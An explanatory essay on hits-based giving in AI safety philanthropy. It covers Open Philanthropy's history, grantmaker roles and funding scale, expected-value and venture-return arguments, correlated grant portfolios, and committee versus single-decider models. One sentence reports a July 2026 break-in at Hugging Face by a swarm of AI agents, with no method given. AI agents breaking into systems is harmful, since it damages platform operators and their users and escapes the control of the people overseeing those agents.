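# Hits-based giving and individual grantmaker judgment in AI safety funding

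## What is hits-based giving, and who makes AI safety grants?

Hits-based giving is a policy of funding many charitable projects that will probably fail, in the expectation that a few large successes will account for most of the good done. One example is a small grant that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, made in 2019. It gave $250,000 to a summer side project in which students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group that studies threats to humanity's survival, planned to train software engineers to work on AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

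That project became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and admits 4 to 7% of applicants. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, recounts this history in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He cites MATS's own report that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and discloses that his wife joined its staff in December. Berger chose this example knowing the grant had succeeded, and nobody can judge a policy of tolerating failure from its successes alone.

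Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out the policy in April 2016 in an essay, *Hits-based giving*. He wrote that the organisation was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failure, so long as the expected value was high enough (Karnofsky, 2016). Expected value is the good that each possible outcome would do, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and added up. The word "hits" comes from businesses such as venture capital, where an investor loses money on most companies and makes it back on one or two.

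### Why AI safety depends on donors

AI safety research is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), control (preventing damage even if the system's goals turn out to be wrong) and governance (work on the laws, standards and institutions around the technology). AI companies do a good deal of this in-house. Philanthropy provides much of the money for work outside the companies, in nonprofit research groups, university labs, policy institutes and training programs like MATS.

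Coefficient Giving (2025), known as Open Philanthropy until that November, attributes the dependence to competitive incentives. A company that makes its AI more capable gets the reward quickly and keeps it, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne mostly by other people. So each company has a reason to spend less on safety than the public would want. Governments could fill the gap, but Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that they move more slowly than the technology and that the government AI safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere have had trouble keeping staff.

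Smith's example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving helped to start. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two key outside organisations to analyse the breach. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Berger says that this kind of infrastructure would clearly not exist without philanthropy. He runs Coefficient Giving, so he has an interest in making this claim, but the available comparisons mostly support it. The Alignment Project, a fund for outside research that the UK AI Security Institute created, had a little over £27 million ($34 million) in February 2026, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Coefficient Giving's technical AI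 safety team alone gave away $157 million in 2025.

China gives a rough picture of the field without such donors. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent AI safety work there has almost no money, and a graduate who worries about AI risk can choose between an underfunded PhD track and a handful of jobs. Technical safety research in China is nonetheless growing, led by the government, and some firms are trying to sell safety as a service. The example is weaker evidence than it looks because Chinese law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, so a lack of money is not the only constraint on independent groups.

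### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, who has led their philanthropy since 2011. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated that in late 2025 their foundation, Good Ventures, held about $10 billion and Moskovitz personally had about another $11 billion.

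Good Ventures relies on Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation, to find most of its grants. A program officer there, who is responsible for a field or part of one, investigates a project and recommends a grant. Once senior staff approve it, the donor's money goes to the grantee, which hires people and does the work. In the early years, the senior staff who approved grants were Karnofsky and Tuna. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* uses "recommended" for a grant that an investigator had proposed and both of them had approved.

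Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the few with the best evidence. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017. An early version was called GiveWell Labs. This origin is a little surprising, because GiveWell built its reputation on evidence that donors could check, while hits-based giving means backing projects for which no such evidence exists yet. Karnofsky wrote the 2016 essay partly to explain to GiveWell's followers why Open Philanthropy would work by different principles.

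Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The new name marked a shift toward handling other donors' money as well, and its program areas became funds that those donors can join. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, which still supplied roughly four-fifths of the total. Besides AI, Coefficient Giving funds global health, farm animal welfare, housing policy and other causes.

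In September 2026 Smith reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion that year across all causes and had given $7 billion to date. The $7 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the "over $4 billion" that the organisation itself claimed ten months earlier, so the running total deserves less trust than the annual figures.

### What a grantmaker does all day

A grantmaker is anyone whose job is to find, investigate and recommend grants. A member of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team who left in early 2026 after two and a half years published an account of the job that March. It is partly a recruiting pitch, but it is also the most concrete description available.

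In passive grantmaking, the part of the job that outsiders picture, a proposal arrives and the grantmaker reads it, talks to people, and writes a recommendation that senior colleagues can support. The decision is seldom a simple yes or no. The grantmaker can ask for a budget that expands one strand of work and shrinks another, change the length of the grant, make the second half conditional on milestones, suggest a hire, or encourage the applicants to be more ambitious. As a result, researchers may well receive funding for a somewhat different project from the one they proposed.

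In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides what the field is missing before anyone has applied, writes a description of an organisation that could supply it, and looks for someone to found it. This requires views on unsettled questions, such as which threats from AI matter most, or whether information security needs people more urgently than European policy does. Because colleagues have still neglected many topics after a decade of grantmaking, a week or two of ordinary research into one of them can turn up good opportunities.

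In a request for proposals (RFP), a funder publicly invites applications on topics it has chosen, and applicants write the proposals. Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy's technical team judged that shortages of money and talent were holding the field back more than a shortage of useful research ideas, and it released a detailed RFP on its priority research directions. Berger credits this with helping to more than triple the team's giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025. Smaller funders also issue RFPs. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* has about $10 million to allocate, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safer.

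Coefficient Giving has recently moved towards more active grantmaking. In 2026 it closed its request for proposals on AI governance to free staff to find founders, and in September it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety initiatives. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, the project offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale. Starting organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing old grants. It also gives the grantmaker's own opinions more influence, and Berger warns his staff against becoming the kind of funder who thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

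The former grantmaker guessed that he spent about a third of his time on things other than grants. He advised grantees on strategy, wrote memos for colleagues, introduced people who might work together, and helped hire and train other grantmakers. This work doesn't move money directly, but much of a grantmaker's influence on a field may come from it.

### Very few people, a great deal of money

The same account estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The author spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including program leaders, advisers and people in related roles raises it to perhaps 70 to 90. They are spread across Coefficient Giving and several smaller funders, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund.

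He estimated that they directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and expected the total to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Dividing $1 billion by 30 to 60 people gives roughly $17 million to $33 million each. Coefficient Giving's figures from May 2026 are higher. It expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from Good Ventures alone, and told job applicants that a new AI grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

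A funder has every reason to quote a large number in a recruiting notice. Some of the millions that a recruit would "move" also renew grants to organisations that the funder already knows and likes, which takes much less judgment than betting on five students. Berger had been more cautious in March, when he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because staff would be busy building organisations that could absorb money later. Even if the notice overstates the amount by a factor of three, a new recruit still directs about $10 million in a year, enough to pay a large number of researchers.

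Coefficient Giving's staff say that this shortage of people holds back good grants, and that with one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars sit in an account for another year. One reader of the May notice doubted this, arguing that several well-known organisations, including MATS, could each absorb another $10 million, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes such grants with temporary staff who investigate for a month or two. The funder replied that some grantees are deliberately looking for other donors, some could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard for funding, and some are waiting in a queue that nobody has time to work through. The reply is convincing about new organisations, where finding a founder is slow. For grantees the funder already rates highly, it suggests that part of the shortage comes from how much investigation Coefficient Giving requires before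 giving them more.

The mismatch could get much worse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety rather than causes such as global health. The money could also shrink. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to the field's funding if the leading AI companies lost most of their value within two years, and suspects that existing donors, including Moskovitz, are already heavily invested in AI.

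### Two claims to keep apart

Karnofsky's essay argues that grants with a high chance of failure are worth making when success would be large enough. It also argues that one well-informed person should largely choose the grants in a field, with senior staff checking the reasoning but no committee that has to agree. Five months later, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that Open Philanthropy's process deliberately put major weight on the views of individual leaders and program officers in choosing strategies and causes as well as grants.

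Backing long shots and letting one person pick them are separate ideas, though they are easy to confuse because the same people argue for both and the same grants illustrate both. A foundation could accept everything Karnofsky says about risk and still have a committee choose, perhaps with an instruction to fund any proposal that one member loves and the others dislike. It could also let a single trusted officer spend the whole budget on safe, well-proven charities. The 2019 grant to the Stanford students is some evidence that long shots can succeed, but it is hardly evidence that one person should pick them, since nobody knows whether a committee would have turned the students down.

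## Why fund projects that will probably fail?

Suppose a donor can spend $1 million on one of two grants. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky gave this example in his 2016 essay and counted the two grants as equally promising, because 10% of 5,000 is 500.

The example shows only that a funder who wants the highest expected value has no reason to mind failure as such. To justify a policy of backing projects that will probably fail, Karnofsky must also claim that the long shots open to a philanthropist often have a higher expected value than the safe options. This is an empirical claim, and it could be false.

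The case for funding risky projects also depends on how good the safe options are. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger estimates that well-studied health programs save a life for around $5,000, so $1 million saves about 200 people. To match that, a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of success has to save 2,000 people when it works, and one with a 1% chance has to save 20,000. Open Philanthropy at first required only that its grants do more good than giving cash to people in extreme poverty. Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* explains that the best global health charities are harder to beat than cash transfers.

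### Why the best grants may lack evidence

Good evidence that a project works usually exists because someone has already paid for a long effort to collect it. A funder who insists on evidence therefore tends to end up in fields that other funders have already explored, where another million dollars makes less difference. Some work, such as basic research or an attempt to change a law, is also very hard to test in advance. Karnofsky drops the requirement of a high chance of success for much the same reason, since a funder usually needs strong evidence before it can honestly call a large success likely.

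His other argument is that private donors have a freedom that governments and companies lack, and they waste it if they fund what a government would have funded anyway. Governments have far more money but must justify their spending to voters, and companies need a profit. A private donor can wait decades for a result, put up with many failures and back an idea that most people find strange.

Karnofsky pointed his readers to *Black Swan Farming* (Graham, 2012), an essay on startups that makes a similar argument. Graham drew on his experience at Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies. He reasoned that people quickly take up obviously good ideas, which leaves the best opportunities among ideas that look bad. But he also warned that the vast majority of ideas that seem bad are bad. A funder therefore shouldn't treat a lack of evidence as a reason to fund a project, and still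 needs some way to choose. Karnofsky asked how much a problem matters, how few others are working on it and whether anyone can make progress on it, and then relied on people who know the field extremely well.

Four years earlier, Karnofsky (2012) had leaned the other way in *Trading Off Upside vs. Track Record*. He considered the likelihood of success much easier to judge than the size of a possible success, and he preferred a project with only good odds to one with only a large upside. One of his examples was Airbnb, which an experienced investment firm had turned down because it wasn't sure how big the company would get. Graham also used Airbnb as an example, and concluded from it that investors should back more ideas that sound crazy.

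Both lessons seem right, but they are in tension. If nobody can recognise a large upside in advance, funding many long shots is a sensible way to catch a few big successes, but the "10%" and the "5,000" in Karnofsky's example are then guesses. If the true chance is 2%, the risky grant prevents 100 deaths on average and the safe grant is five times better. Funders learn very slowly from experience that they have made this kind of mistake. If each grant has a 10% chance of success, ten in a row will fail 35% of the time. If each has a 2% chance, ten in a row will fail 82% of the time, so a funder can infer fairly little from a run of failures about which chance its grants have.

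Coefficient Giving now concedes much of this. In a 2025 rewrite of Karnofsky's essay, it suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, which it considers a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants even when a riskier one looks better in theory. Berger once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, with little worth funding in between, but he now thinks a funder can find excellent grants at any level of risk.

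### The Green Revolution, the pill and the failures nobody counted

Karnofsky's most vivid example is the Rockefeller Foundation, which in the 1940s paid a team of agricultural scientists, including Norman Borlaug, to breed better crops for poor countries, starting in Mexico. Scientists later adapted the crops to other climates, and India went from famine to exporting wheat. Some estimates credit this "Green Revolution" with saving a billion people from starvation. In a talk whose transcript GiveWell (2017) published, Karnofsky said that if the foundation had demanded a proof beforehand that the research would work, the proof would have been wrong.

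The contraceptive pill has a similar history. In the 1950s the activist Margaret Sanger had the idea and the endocrinologist Gregory Pincus had a research team, but *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that they could not proceed without a $40,000 cheque from Katharine McCormick, a biologist and campaigner for women's rights. Governments at the time did not want to pay for this research.

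Karnofsky's remaining example is the conservative legal movement in the United States. He took it from the political scientist Steven Teles, who argued that conservative donors put a great deal of money into long-term projects whose success they could not predict, and that this changed how the legal profession works. Karnofsky chose his examples for the size of their effects and said he was not judging whether those effects were good. The 2025 rewrite leaves this example out and uses the March of Dimes, which funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, a result few people regret.

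One success on this scale can make up for a very large number of failures. If the Rockefeller Foundation deserves credit for only 1% of the billion lives saved, that is 10 million people. Saving that many at $5,000 each would cost $50 billion. It's hard to think of a run of failed research grants that cost nearly as much.

But we know about these grants because they worked. Karnofsky had noticed this problem before he wrote the essay. In *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, Karnofsky (2012) reviewed a casebook of 100 leading foundation projects since 1900 and found its usefulness "severely limited" because it had no stories of failure. He asked how many failures accompanied the successes at each foundation and in each sector, but the casebook didn't include that information. In 2018 he told Wiblin and Harris that such case studies were "cherry-picked", but that reading them had definitely pushed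 him towards hits-based giving.

Open Philanthropy later paid historians to study particular cases more closely. The list in Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* includes the fight for same-sex marriage, the Affordable Care Act and the fall in the price of HIV drugs. A good historian can establish whether the donor caused the result. This was worth checking because the casebook credited donors too readily. It implied, for example, that Rockefeller's studies of population explained why population growth later slowed. But more case studies of famous outcomes can't show how many similar grants failed. A forum post, *How many hits does hits based giving get*, proposed a study to count the hits, which would have been more useful than another success story.

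The history shows that enormous successes exist and that private donors sometimes get there first, but it gives little evidence of how often. It is also unclear whether the old rate still holds. Of the 14 cases that most impressed Karnofsky, nine dated from before 1950, although 78 of the casebook's 100 cases came later. He suspected that doing good had become more crowded, since US government spending on health rose from 0.26% of GDP in 1902 to about 7% in 2009. Older projects have also had longer to show results. If he was right about crowding, a modern donor should look for hits in fields that governments and other foundations have not yet entered, such as AI safety in 2015.

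### The comparison with venture capital

Investors count their failures, so venture capital offers better data than philanthropy. By 2012 the companies that Y Combinator had funded were worth around $10 billion in total, and Paul Graham reported that two of them, Dropbox and Airbnb, made up about three quarters of it. He thought the biggest winners could return 10,000 times the investment. A firm that invested equal amounts in one such winner and a thousand companies that returned nothing would still end up with about ten times its money.

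Y Combinator is itself a famous success, so a wider sample is a fairer test. The investment firm Correlation Ventures examined over 21,000 investments made between 2004 and 2013. *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2020) reports that 65% of the investment rounds lost money and 4% returned more than ten times the amount invested. The proportions barely changed when the firm repeated the analysis for a later decade, according to *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019).

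*Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) fits a power law to data of this kind. Under a power law, very large outcomes are rare, but much more common than under a bell curve. The lowest return on the fitted curve is 0.35 times the investment, and the probability density is proportional to the return raised to the power of −2.05. On that curve, about 67% of investments lose money and 3% return more than ten times their cost, close to what Correlation Ventures found.

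The average return on the same curve is much harder to estimate because it depends on the largest possible return. The average is 1.6 times an investment's cost if returns are capped at 50 times, 2.4 times if they are capped at 1,000 times, and 7.35 times if there is no cap. The largest real returns of the past two decades ranged from 50 to 1,000 times, so even in a field with tens of thousands of recorded outcomes, the expected value of a typical bet depends on a few very large returns.

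The problem is worse for philanthropists. In *Holden Karnofsky fireside chat 2018*, Karnofsky asks whether preventing human extinction should count as preventing 7 billion deaths or should also include the vastly larger number of people who might live in the future. Whichever number a funder picks, he says, ends up dominating the whole model. An expected-value calculation for an AI safety grant can give almost any result, depending on a figure that nobody can check.

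Skewed returns also don't show that anyone can pick the winners. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, studied 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors. For each investor, they built 1,000 imaginary portfolios by replacing every company with a random one from the same year, industry and region. Real investors were no more likely than the random portfolios to have very large successes, and the best-performing investors did no better than you would expect from the luckiest of as many random pickers. The share of portfolios in which every company failed was about two percentage points lower for real investors.

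This does not prove that judgment is worthless. Knicker and colleagues could not see what investors eventually earned, so they measured a company's success by how much it raised in its next funding round compared with the last. Their random portfolios also included only startups that some investor had already chosen to fund. Investors may be good at rejecting hopeless pitches but unable to tell which of the remaining startups will become huge. That would be awkward for a hits-based funder, but the policy can still work without any skill at spotting hits, as long as the average project in the pool is good enough.

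Scientific results have no market price, so the claim that a few research grants produce most of the value is harder to test. Coefficient Giving reports that many of the science projects it funds stall or finish without materially advancing their field. It contrasts these with David Baker's protein-design laboratory, which it began supporting in 2017. Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. These results are consistent with very skewed returns, but another success story doesn't establish that pattern without a count of all the grants and a common measure of their results.

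### How many grants it takes to get a hit

Karnofsky describes hits-based giving as ten bets, of which nine fail and one makes up for the rest. A funder who makes ten independent bets, each with a 10% chance of success, should not count on a success, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

A funder needs to make more grants when each one is less likely to succeed. Suppose each grant has a 5% chance of being a hit, independently of the others. The chance that 20 grants all fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one hit is 64%. With 50 grants it rises to 92%. The main practical reason for a hits-based funder to make many grants is that a handful of long shots will probably produce nothing, even if the funder chose them well.

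The calculation changes if the grants all depend on the same assumption. Many AI safety projects, for instance, rely on the assumption that researchers can learn something about much more powerful models from experiments on today's models. Suppose that 20 grants share one assumption, that it has a 50% chance of being right, and that each grant has a 10% chance of being a hit if the assumption is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each grant still has a 5% chance overall, and the expected number of hits is still one. But if the assumption is wrong, every grant fails, so the chance of at least one hit falls to 44%.

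| Portfolio | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent grants | 1 | 64% | 8% |
| 50 independent grants | 2.5 | 92% | 46% |
| 20 grants on one shared premise | 1 | 44% | 16% |
| 50 grants on one shared premise | 2.5 | just under 50% | 44% |

Making more grants on the same premise can't raise a funder's chance of a hit above 50%, the chance that the premise is right. In exchange, the funder gets a better chance of several hits at once when the premise holds, as the figures for 20 grants show. Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Picking Winners*, found the same pattern when they simulated venture portfolios using data on 9,255 deals. When they let deals succeed or fail together, the expected number of successes barely changed, but a modest number became less likely and an extreme number more likely. They set the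 deals' chances of success using their own rule, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

This should worry a funder only if a second hit is worth less than the first. If each hit does as much good as the last, only the expected number of hits matters, and the shared premise does no harm. If the first hit solves most of the problem, the funder should care about the chance of getting at least one, which the shared premise has cut by almost a third. AI safety looks more like the second case to the extent that researchers are all trying to solve one problem, and more like the first where projects deal with separate dangers or each trained researcher adds something new.

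Karnofsky avoided committing the whole organisation to one cause, partly because a funder that does so takes on all the idiosyncrasies of that cause. If Coefficient Giving's view of AI turned out to be mistaken, it would still have its malaria and farm animal grants. But spreading money across causes doesn't protect the AI safety portfolio itself. The equivalent there would be to fund people who disagree about how AI will develop and what could go wrong.

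### When a grant can do harm

A startup investor who backs a bad company loses only the investment. Karnofsky's example also assumes that the worst a grant can do is nothing. Suppose instead that the risky grant has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 5% chance of causing 8,000. Its expected value is then 500 minus 400, or 100 deaths prevented, which is plainly worse than preventing 500 for certain. The possibility of harm also makes the estimate fragile. If the chance of harm is 6.25% instead of 5%, the expected value is zero, and no grantmaker can tell those two probabilities apart.

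Making more grants does not solve this problem either, because it raises the chance that at least one will cause serious harm as well as the chance that at least one will be a hit. If twenty independent grants each have a 5% chance of causing serious harm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

In AI safety, well-informed people can disagree about whether a project's likely effect is good or bad. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which brings money to companies racing to build more powerful systems. A training program may produce people who later work on making AI more capable. The usual defence is that companies would have developed the technique or hired the people anyway, so the grant adds safety without adding much speed. That defence is sometimes right, but it depends on what would have happened without the grant,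 which is about the hardest thing for a grantmaker to know.

Money can also damage a young field directly. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris about research by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser on how academic fields grow. Supporters of nanotechnology and, he believed, of cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them) created hype and media coverage without building strong ties to scientists. They made some topics so disreputable that academics could hardly work on them. Karnofsky called this a mistake he really did not want to repeat with AI alignment.

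In 2016, he suggested that grantmakers deal with the risk of harm by considering a project's best and worst plausible cases, meaning how much good it would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals and how much damage it could do if it were misguided. They would use the best case as a proxy for the project's importance, and the worst case to decide how cautious to be and how hard to look for counterarguments before going ahead. Under the stricter 2025 rewrite, funders aim for projects whose worst case is acceptable.

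This is a reasonable habit, and it would at least catch the grant in the example above, where the worst case is larger than the best. It works well when the damage is limited and easy to picture, as with a clumsy lobbying campaign that sets a bill back by a few years, but less well for AI. For almost any AI safety grant, somebody can tell a story in which it slightly hastens a catastrophe, so a funder that took every such story seriously would fund almost nothing. A funder that considers only "plausible" stories has to rely on the grantmaker's own sense of what is plausible, and the grantmaker who is most excited about a project is likely to find its worst case the least plausible. When several funders consider the same project separately, it goes ahead even if only the most optimistic of them says yes (the unilateralist's curse).

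## Why let one person decide instead of a committee?

If several people must agree before a foundation makes a grant, the most optimistic of them can't get a bad project funded alone. Karnofsky was willing to give up much of this protection because he thought that requiring agreement would also block many of the best projects. In his 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, he advises a hits-based funder to keep the number of people who set strategy and make decisions as small as possible. He hoped that Chloe Cockburn would eventually make most of the decisions about criminal justice reform, and that Lewis Bollard would do the same for farm animal welfare. They would ask many people for advice but decide for themselves what to do with it.

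### Why a committee might turn down the best idea

The argument starts from Graham's point that the best remaining startup opportunities tend to look bad. Karnofsky's ideal grant surprises him, and perhaps puts him off, when a trusted colleague first describes it.

Someone who sees the value of such an idea often relies on knowledge from years of reading and conversation, which is hard to pass on. Karnofsky gives the example of macroeconomic stabilisation policy, which governments use to limit recessions and inflation. His staff formed their views on it over years of discussion, and he suspects that other funders neglect parts of it because it is so hard to explain. Cockburn's views on criminal justice also drew on years of conversations, and sharing notes from many of them would have been impractical.

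When committee members see a problem very differently and none of them can fully explain what they know, they settle on something everyone can accept. Karnofsky expects such a compromise to be "defensible and reasonable" but very unlikely to have an extraordinary upside. Even before the committee meets, staff who know they will have to justify a grant may avoid one with a complicated case. Open Philanthropy tried to reduce this pressure by having other staff write the public explanation after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

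Karnofsky takes a similar view of outside experts. He wants his staff to know what experts think without deferring to them, partly because changing expert opinion on an important topic could itself be a hit. He asks only that a funder be willing to take sides when experts disagree, and he would see it as a bad sign if nobody with long experience of an issue agreed with Open Philanthropy. So a program officer may back a view that only a minority of experts hold, as long as some do.

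Graham's warning that most bad-looking ideas really are bad still applies. Karnofsky adds that funders who look for exciting projects that nobody else supports, without understanding the field, will be drawn to projects that others rejected for good reasons. He relies on deep knowledge to prevent this. But outsiders can't easily distinguish an officer who can't fully explain a sound judgment from one who can't explain a hunch. Karnofsky tests an officer by asking about possible failures and seeing whether she has already thought about them. This is a good way to catch officers who haven't done the work, but those who have are often wrong too.

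The conclusion also goes further than the argument supports. Karnofsky says he would be more optimistic about "a world of individuals pursuing ideas that they're excited about" than about a world where people must first reach a consensus. That is a reason to let many people decide separately. When a field's main funder puts one program officer in charge, it removes the committee, but the field's funding then depends largely on what excites one person.

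### Betting on projects, people or processes

A wealthy family that wants to give away billions can't study every grant, so it has to delegate. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) compared three ways to delegate, using research into new malaria treatments as an example.

In project-based giving, a program officer finds a malaria project and presents it to the donor or the board, who decide whether it is likely to succeed. This is the easiest method for a donor to feel confident in, but it gives the decision to someone who knows less than the officer, who knows less than the scientists. Karnofsky has often seen officers respond by recommending the grants they can easily justify instead of the ones they think are best.

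Process-based giving relies on rules. The donor invites proposals, asks each member of a technical board to rate them on several criteria, and combines the ratings using a formula chosen in advance. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, often works roughly this way. A process brings in experts and makes favouritism harder, and Karnofsky thinks it can be excellent for a government that wants to avoid unfair or low-quality grants. But applicants learn to write proposals that score well, and once some do, others may have to follow. The rules can also shut out good work that their designers didn't anticipate, and combining more opinions leaves less room for an unusual choice.

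In people-based giving, the donor finds an officer they trust and accepts her malaria grant without knowing the details of the research. Karnofsky expects this approach, done well, to get the best results. Officers can do the same by finding researchers or campaigners whose judgment they trust and giving them money with few conditions.

He admits that everything then depends on picking the right people, and that he knows of no quick and reliable way to do it. Through hiring, Open Philanthropy's staff had come to feel that the only good way to evaluate people was to work with them for a long time. This is a serious problem for a foundation entering a new field, because it has to choose an officer before it has worked with her and before it knows enough to judge her advice.

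An officer with this much freedom can also choose arbitrarily, for instance by favouring people she knows. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that some program officers were friends with many of the people best suited to be their advisers and grantees, and that he lived with people who shared his interests. He thought a strict rule against taking advice from friends would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most. Instead, he wanted staff to disclose their connections and consult colleagues who had none.

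He also admits that a funder who simply looks for impressive people will find those who have already succeeded, often in fields that are already popular. This defeats much of the purpose of trusting individuals, which was that they might find what everyone else had missed.

In practice, Open Philanthropy combined these approaches. Karnofsky and Tuna questioned officers closely about their grants, largely to learn how far to trust each officer. Under a guideline called the 50/40/10 rule, they still wanted to find much of an officer's portfolio convincing.

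### Two judges and a hundred proposals

Sah and Stiglitz had worked out part of this problem three decades earlier in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the American Economic Review in 1986), which compares two ways of organising people who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from one judge and then another, while in a polyarchy either judge can approve it alone, even if the other has rejected it. They were mainly thinking of bureaucracies and markets, but they noted that the model also applies within large organisations. Like Karnofsky, they assumed that nobody can fully communicate what they know, so the judges in their model can only say yes or no.

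If each judge independently approves a project with probability *p*, a hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). Suppose that each judge approves a good project with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.2, and that 10 good and 90 bad proposals arrive. On average, they fund the following:

| Who decides | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Share of grants that are good |
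|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 6 | 18 | 25% |
| Two judges who must agree | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% |
| Two judges who can each approve alone | 8.4 | 32.4 | 21% |

The judges who must agree miss almost two thirds of the good proposals. The grants they do make have a much better record, so anyone who looked only at those grants would probably prefer these judges.

Sah and Stiglitz suggest choosing between the rules by looking at the projects that get mixed reviews, since both rules give the same result when the judges agree. Here the judges disagree about 4.8 good projects and 28.8 bad ones, or six bad projects for every good one. If a good grant gains more than six times what a bad grant loses (the good that the money could have done elsewhere), the funder should let either judge approve. If it gains less, the funder should require both to approve.

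A single judge is never the best choice in this example. She funds half of the projects on which two judges would disagree, so her results always fall halfway between those of two independent champions and those of two judges who must agree. If each good grant gains 20 units and each bad one loses 1, the champions produce a net gain of 135.6 units, the single judge 102, and the two who must agree 68.4. If a good grant gains only 3 units, the order reverses and the champions produce a net loss. So if hits matter most, the model supports Karnofsky's case against requiring agreement, but it also suggests that several independent champions are better than one.

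The champions' advantage depends on having plenty of money, because they make almost 41 grants while the judges who must agree make about seven. A funder that can afford only seven should fund the projects that both judges like, since half of those are good, compared with a fifth of the projects that at least one champion likes. Coefficient Giving says that it is shorter of grantmakers than of money, which would favour the champions if the second champion's reading took no time. But the second champion has to read the 76 proposals that the first one rejected, which makes 176 readings in total. If the foundation could find 176 similar proposals and have one judge read each, it would fund 10.6 good projects and 31.7 bad ones, which is more good projects and fewer bad ones than the two champions would fund. This is an argument for a single decider, but only where good new proposals are easy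 to find.

Judges may also change their standards when the rule changes. Only four of the 76 rejected proposals are good, so a second champion should be stricter than the first judge of a fresh pile. Champions who can't tell which proposals have already been rejected should be stricter about all of them, and Sah and Stiglitz show that they should set a higher bar than judges in a hierarchy. In one special case, where a good project gains as much as a bad one loses and all the judges choose their standards well, the polyarchy does better whenever fewer than half of the proposals are good. With fixed standards, a worse pool of proposals favours the hierarchy instead. The result changes because strict champions can reject the bad projects on their own, while each good project still gets two chances.

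### How venture capitalists vote

Some investment firms have adopted the champion rule. The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson had turned down many startups that later succeeded. It blamed this on requiring too much internal agreement, so it let a single yes vote trigger an investment. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) describes this case but cautions that a new voting threshold may not have the intended effect. For example, partners might become more cautious once they know that their own vote is enough.

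*Catching outliers*, by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, found that major venture capital firms let one partner's support decide an early-stage investment but use a majority vote for later-stage ones. The firms say they want to catch outliers. In the paper's model, each partner learns about a different aspect of a startup, and a future superstar may be excellent in one way and flawed in others. One partner's support should be enough if a few investments are worth vastly more than the rest. Otherwise, the firm should require more agreement. By analogy, a foundation might let any one grantmaker back an unknown founder but require broader support before renewing a large grant to an established organisation.

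This practice isn't a precedent for the lone program officer, because a founder who pitches to a partnership needs to win over only one of several partners, while a researcher in a field with one program officer has to win over that particular person.

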